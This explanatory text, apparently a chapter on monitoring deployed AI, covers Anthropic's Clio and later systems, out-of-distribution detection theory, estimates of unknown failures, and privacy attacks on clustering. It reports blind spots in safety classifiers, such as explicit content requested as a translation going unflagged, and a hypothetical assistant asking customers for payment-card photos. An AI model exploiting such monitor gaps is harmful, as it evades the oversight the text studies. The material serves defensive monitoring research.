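The best evidence that Clio can discover failures comes from real misuse. In one large group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post accompanying the paper, dates this to late September 2024. Another group contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude.

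Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing monitors. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged that group. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

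Nobody knows how much misuse Clio missed over the same period. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove the absence of a behaviour, and that it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Its users also choose where to look. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, Anthropic selected conversations about American politics and then grouped them.

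The choice of facet matters just as much. If the refund company grouped conversations by what the customer wants, the ones involving card photos would be spread among thousands of ordinary refund requests. Grouping by what the assistant asks customers to send would separate them at once, but somebody has to think of using that facet.

### Later systems

Anthropic soon used Clio to study the economy as well as misuse. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the company's first index of AI use at work drew on about a million conversations from one week. In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on a pilot with three outside research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote questions that Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations, and received only the grouped answers.

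Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that results were sensitive to the wording of the questions and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

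Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the system can also overstate problems. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in every one. The instructions for naming groups slightly favour descriptions of harm, so ordinary agreement with a user may appear as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so group sizes are a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to groups based on topic, and Anthropic says nobody should cite them for judgements about Claude's behaviour.

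*LOGOS* (2025) applies automated grouping directly to failures and compares the groups with an existing list of failures in multi-agent AI systems. The list and the open search each found failures that the other missed. Two of the listed failures, conversation resets and withheld information, had no matching group. Eight groups matched nothing on the list, including one for errors in handling login credentials and one for overconfident false statements.

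*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorts records of failed runs into types without preset categories, and reports that these types improved a live monitor. But the method starts with runs already counted as failures, so it can find new types of failure only among those. The paper also cautions that the model may explain a failure plausibly but incorrectly, and that the same failures can be grouped in several reasonable ways.

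### Why no detector finds every anomaly

Anomaly detection only partly avoids the critics' objection. Nobody has to describe the failure in advance, but any useful detector leaves some possible conversations unflagged, and it will miss a new failure that produces only such conversations.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) analyses algorithms that train only on examples of known classes and must then recognise inputs from classes they have never seen. The task is learnable if, with enough training data, an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any available detector could achieve, whatever the new classes look like. The paper proves that the task is not learnable in several settings and gives conditions under which it is learnable in others.

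One condition that a learnable problem must meet appears in the longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). If π is the share of new cases, then

lowest error on all cases = (1 − π) × lowest error on known cases + π × lowest error on new cases.

This holds only if a single detector can do as well as possible on both known and new cases. No detector can do that when the two can look identical to it. For example, customers have always sent the refund assistant photos of damaged goods. A detector that detects only whether a customer has attached a picture must either flag photos of torn jackets along with those of bank cards, or miss the bank cards.

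Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a fixed amount of data must be enough for every problem in a class, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the problem. Several of the impossible cases become learnable under the second, weaker requirement. An operator still can't use this result to work out how much data is needed to detect an unknown failure.

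An anomaly detector also has a target and a baseline, even if nobody has written them down. If it compares the embeddings of this week's conversations with last month's, its baseline is last month's conversations and its target is wording that differs from them. If the assistant had been asking for card photos all last month, the detector would not flag those requests.

### When the search finds nothing

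A single confirmed case proves that a failure exists, even if the search that found it was haphazard. If an employee comes across one card photo by accident, the company can act right away. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, for the same reason that a monitor that raises no alarms is weak evidence.

Part of this can be estimated from the failures that the search does find. The Good-Turing estimator, which statisticians also use to estimate how many animals belong to species that nobody has recorded yet, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose experts read 2,000 random conversations and find 12 types of failure, four of them only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new type is then about

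4 / 2,000 = 0.2%,

which would mean about 200 such conversations a day.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it. The method uses the same betting argument as the sequential alarms described earlier. The developer keeps testing until the limit falls below a chosen level. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks.

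The limit applies to how often new failures occur, not to how bad they are. It also requires someone to recognise each failure and decide whether it is new. Reviewers who see nothing wrong with a card photo won't record it, and the estimate will be too low. The basic method assumes that test sessions come from the same fixed mix of tasks as later use. Under that assumption, the chance of a new failure can only fall as testing goes on. After release, an update or a new kind of customer can raise it again.

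The operator can test the whole search by planting unfamiliar failures. Someone outside the search team invents ten types, inserts them at different frequencies into a stored copy of a week's conversations, and tells the team nothing about them. If the team finds six, its discovery rate for such failures is 60%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the live system has an unlisted failure of similar size and difficulty. With a discovery rate of 60%, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 15%, but with a rate of 10%, it lowers it only to 28%. (The calculation assumes that the team checks its findings, so it never reports a failure that isn't there.)

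The team should report its results by failure frequency, because it may find every failure that occurs once in 100 conversations but none that occur once in 10,000. To make the planted failures less predictable, the person who invents them can draw on incident databases or work in a different department from the people who wrote the target list.

### Turning a discovery into a target

Once somebody notices that the assistant is asking for card photos, the company can treat this like any other target behaviour. It first writes a description, such as "the assistant asks for a picture or the full number of a payment card", and has two reviewers try it out.

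Next, the team counts cases in stored conversations. A search of the last 90 days for replies that mention both a card and a photo might show that the requests began on the day of an update and have continued at about 50 a day. A search based on the first examples mainly finds cases with similar wording, so reviewers should also check a random sample of replies that ask for any kind of file. The assistant might sometimes ask for "a picture of your Visa", which the search would miss. The size of the group in which the problem first appeared is a poor substitute for this count. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and using open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains.

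The baseline should come from the weeks before the update. The assistant should never ask for a card photo, so the tolerated rate is zero, and those weeks are mainly useful for measuring how often the LLM judge flags harmless conversations. The company then adds confirmed cases to the test set, along with harmless lookalikes such as requests for a photo of a torn jacket.

### Dividing the effort, and the cost to privacy

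Open search can be added with little effect on monitoring the listed targets. If the refund company's reviewers spent 5% of their time on it, they would label 4,750 conversations a day for wrongful denials instead of 5,000, which increases the typical error of the estimated failure rate by about 3%. They would also read 1,750 conversations a week without a checklist, enough for a 58% chance of seeing at least one card request. Having readers with different jobs helps, since a security engineer will notice things that a refund specialist won't.

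The company should search more after big changes, when unlisted failures are most likely. For example, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations in which Claude was operating a computer in October 2024, shortly after releasing that feature. The company also has reason to continue if reviewers keep finding types of failure that they have seen only once. If the team finds nothing new for weeks but still finds planted failures, it can return some of its search time to the listed targets.

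Reading a conversation exposes the person who wrote it, and automated grouping reduces this exposure without eliminating it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial patient chats processed with a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible on its live system but far too difficult to be worthwhile, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London who spent two weeks auditing the pilot's published data could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. They want formal privacy guarantees, which the Urania system already provides.

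Stronger privacy protection can make failures harder to find. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies, and failures that affect fewer people than the minimum may disappear from the results. With a minimum of 100 customers, the card photos could appear after two days of data, while a failure that affects two customers a week would take almost a year to appear. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results.
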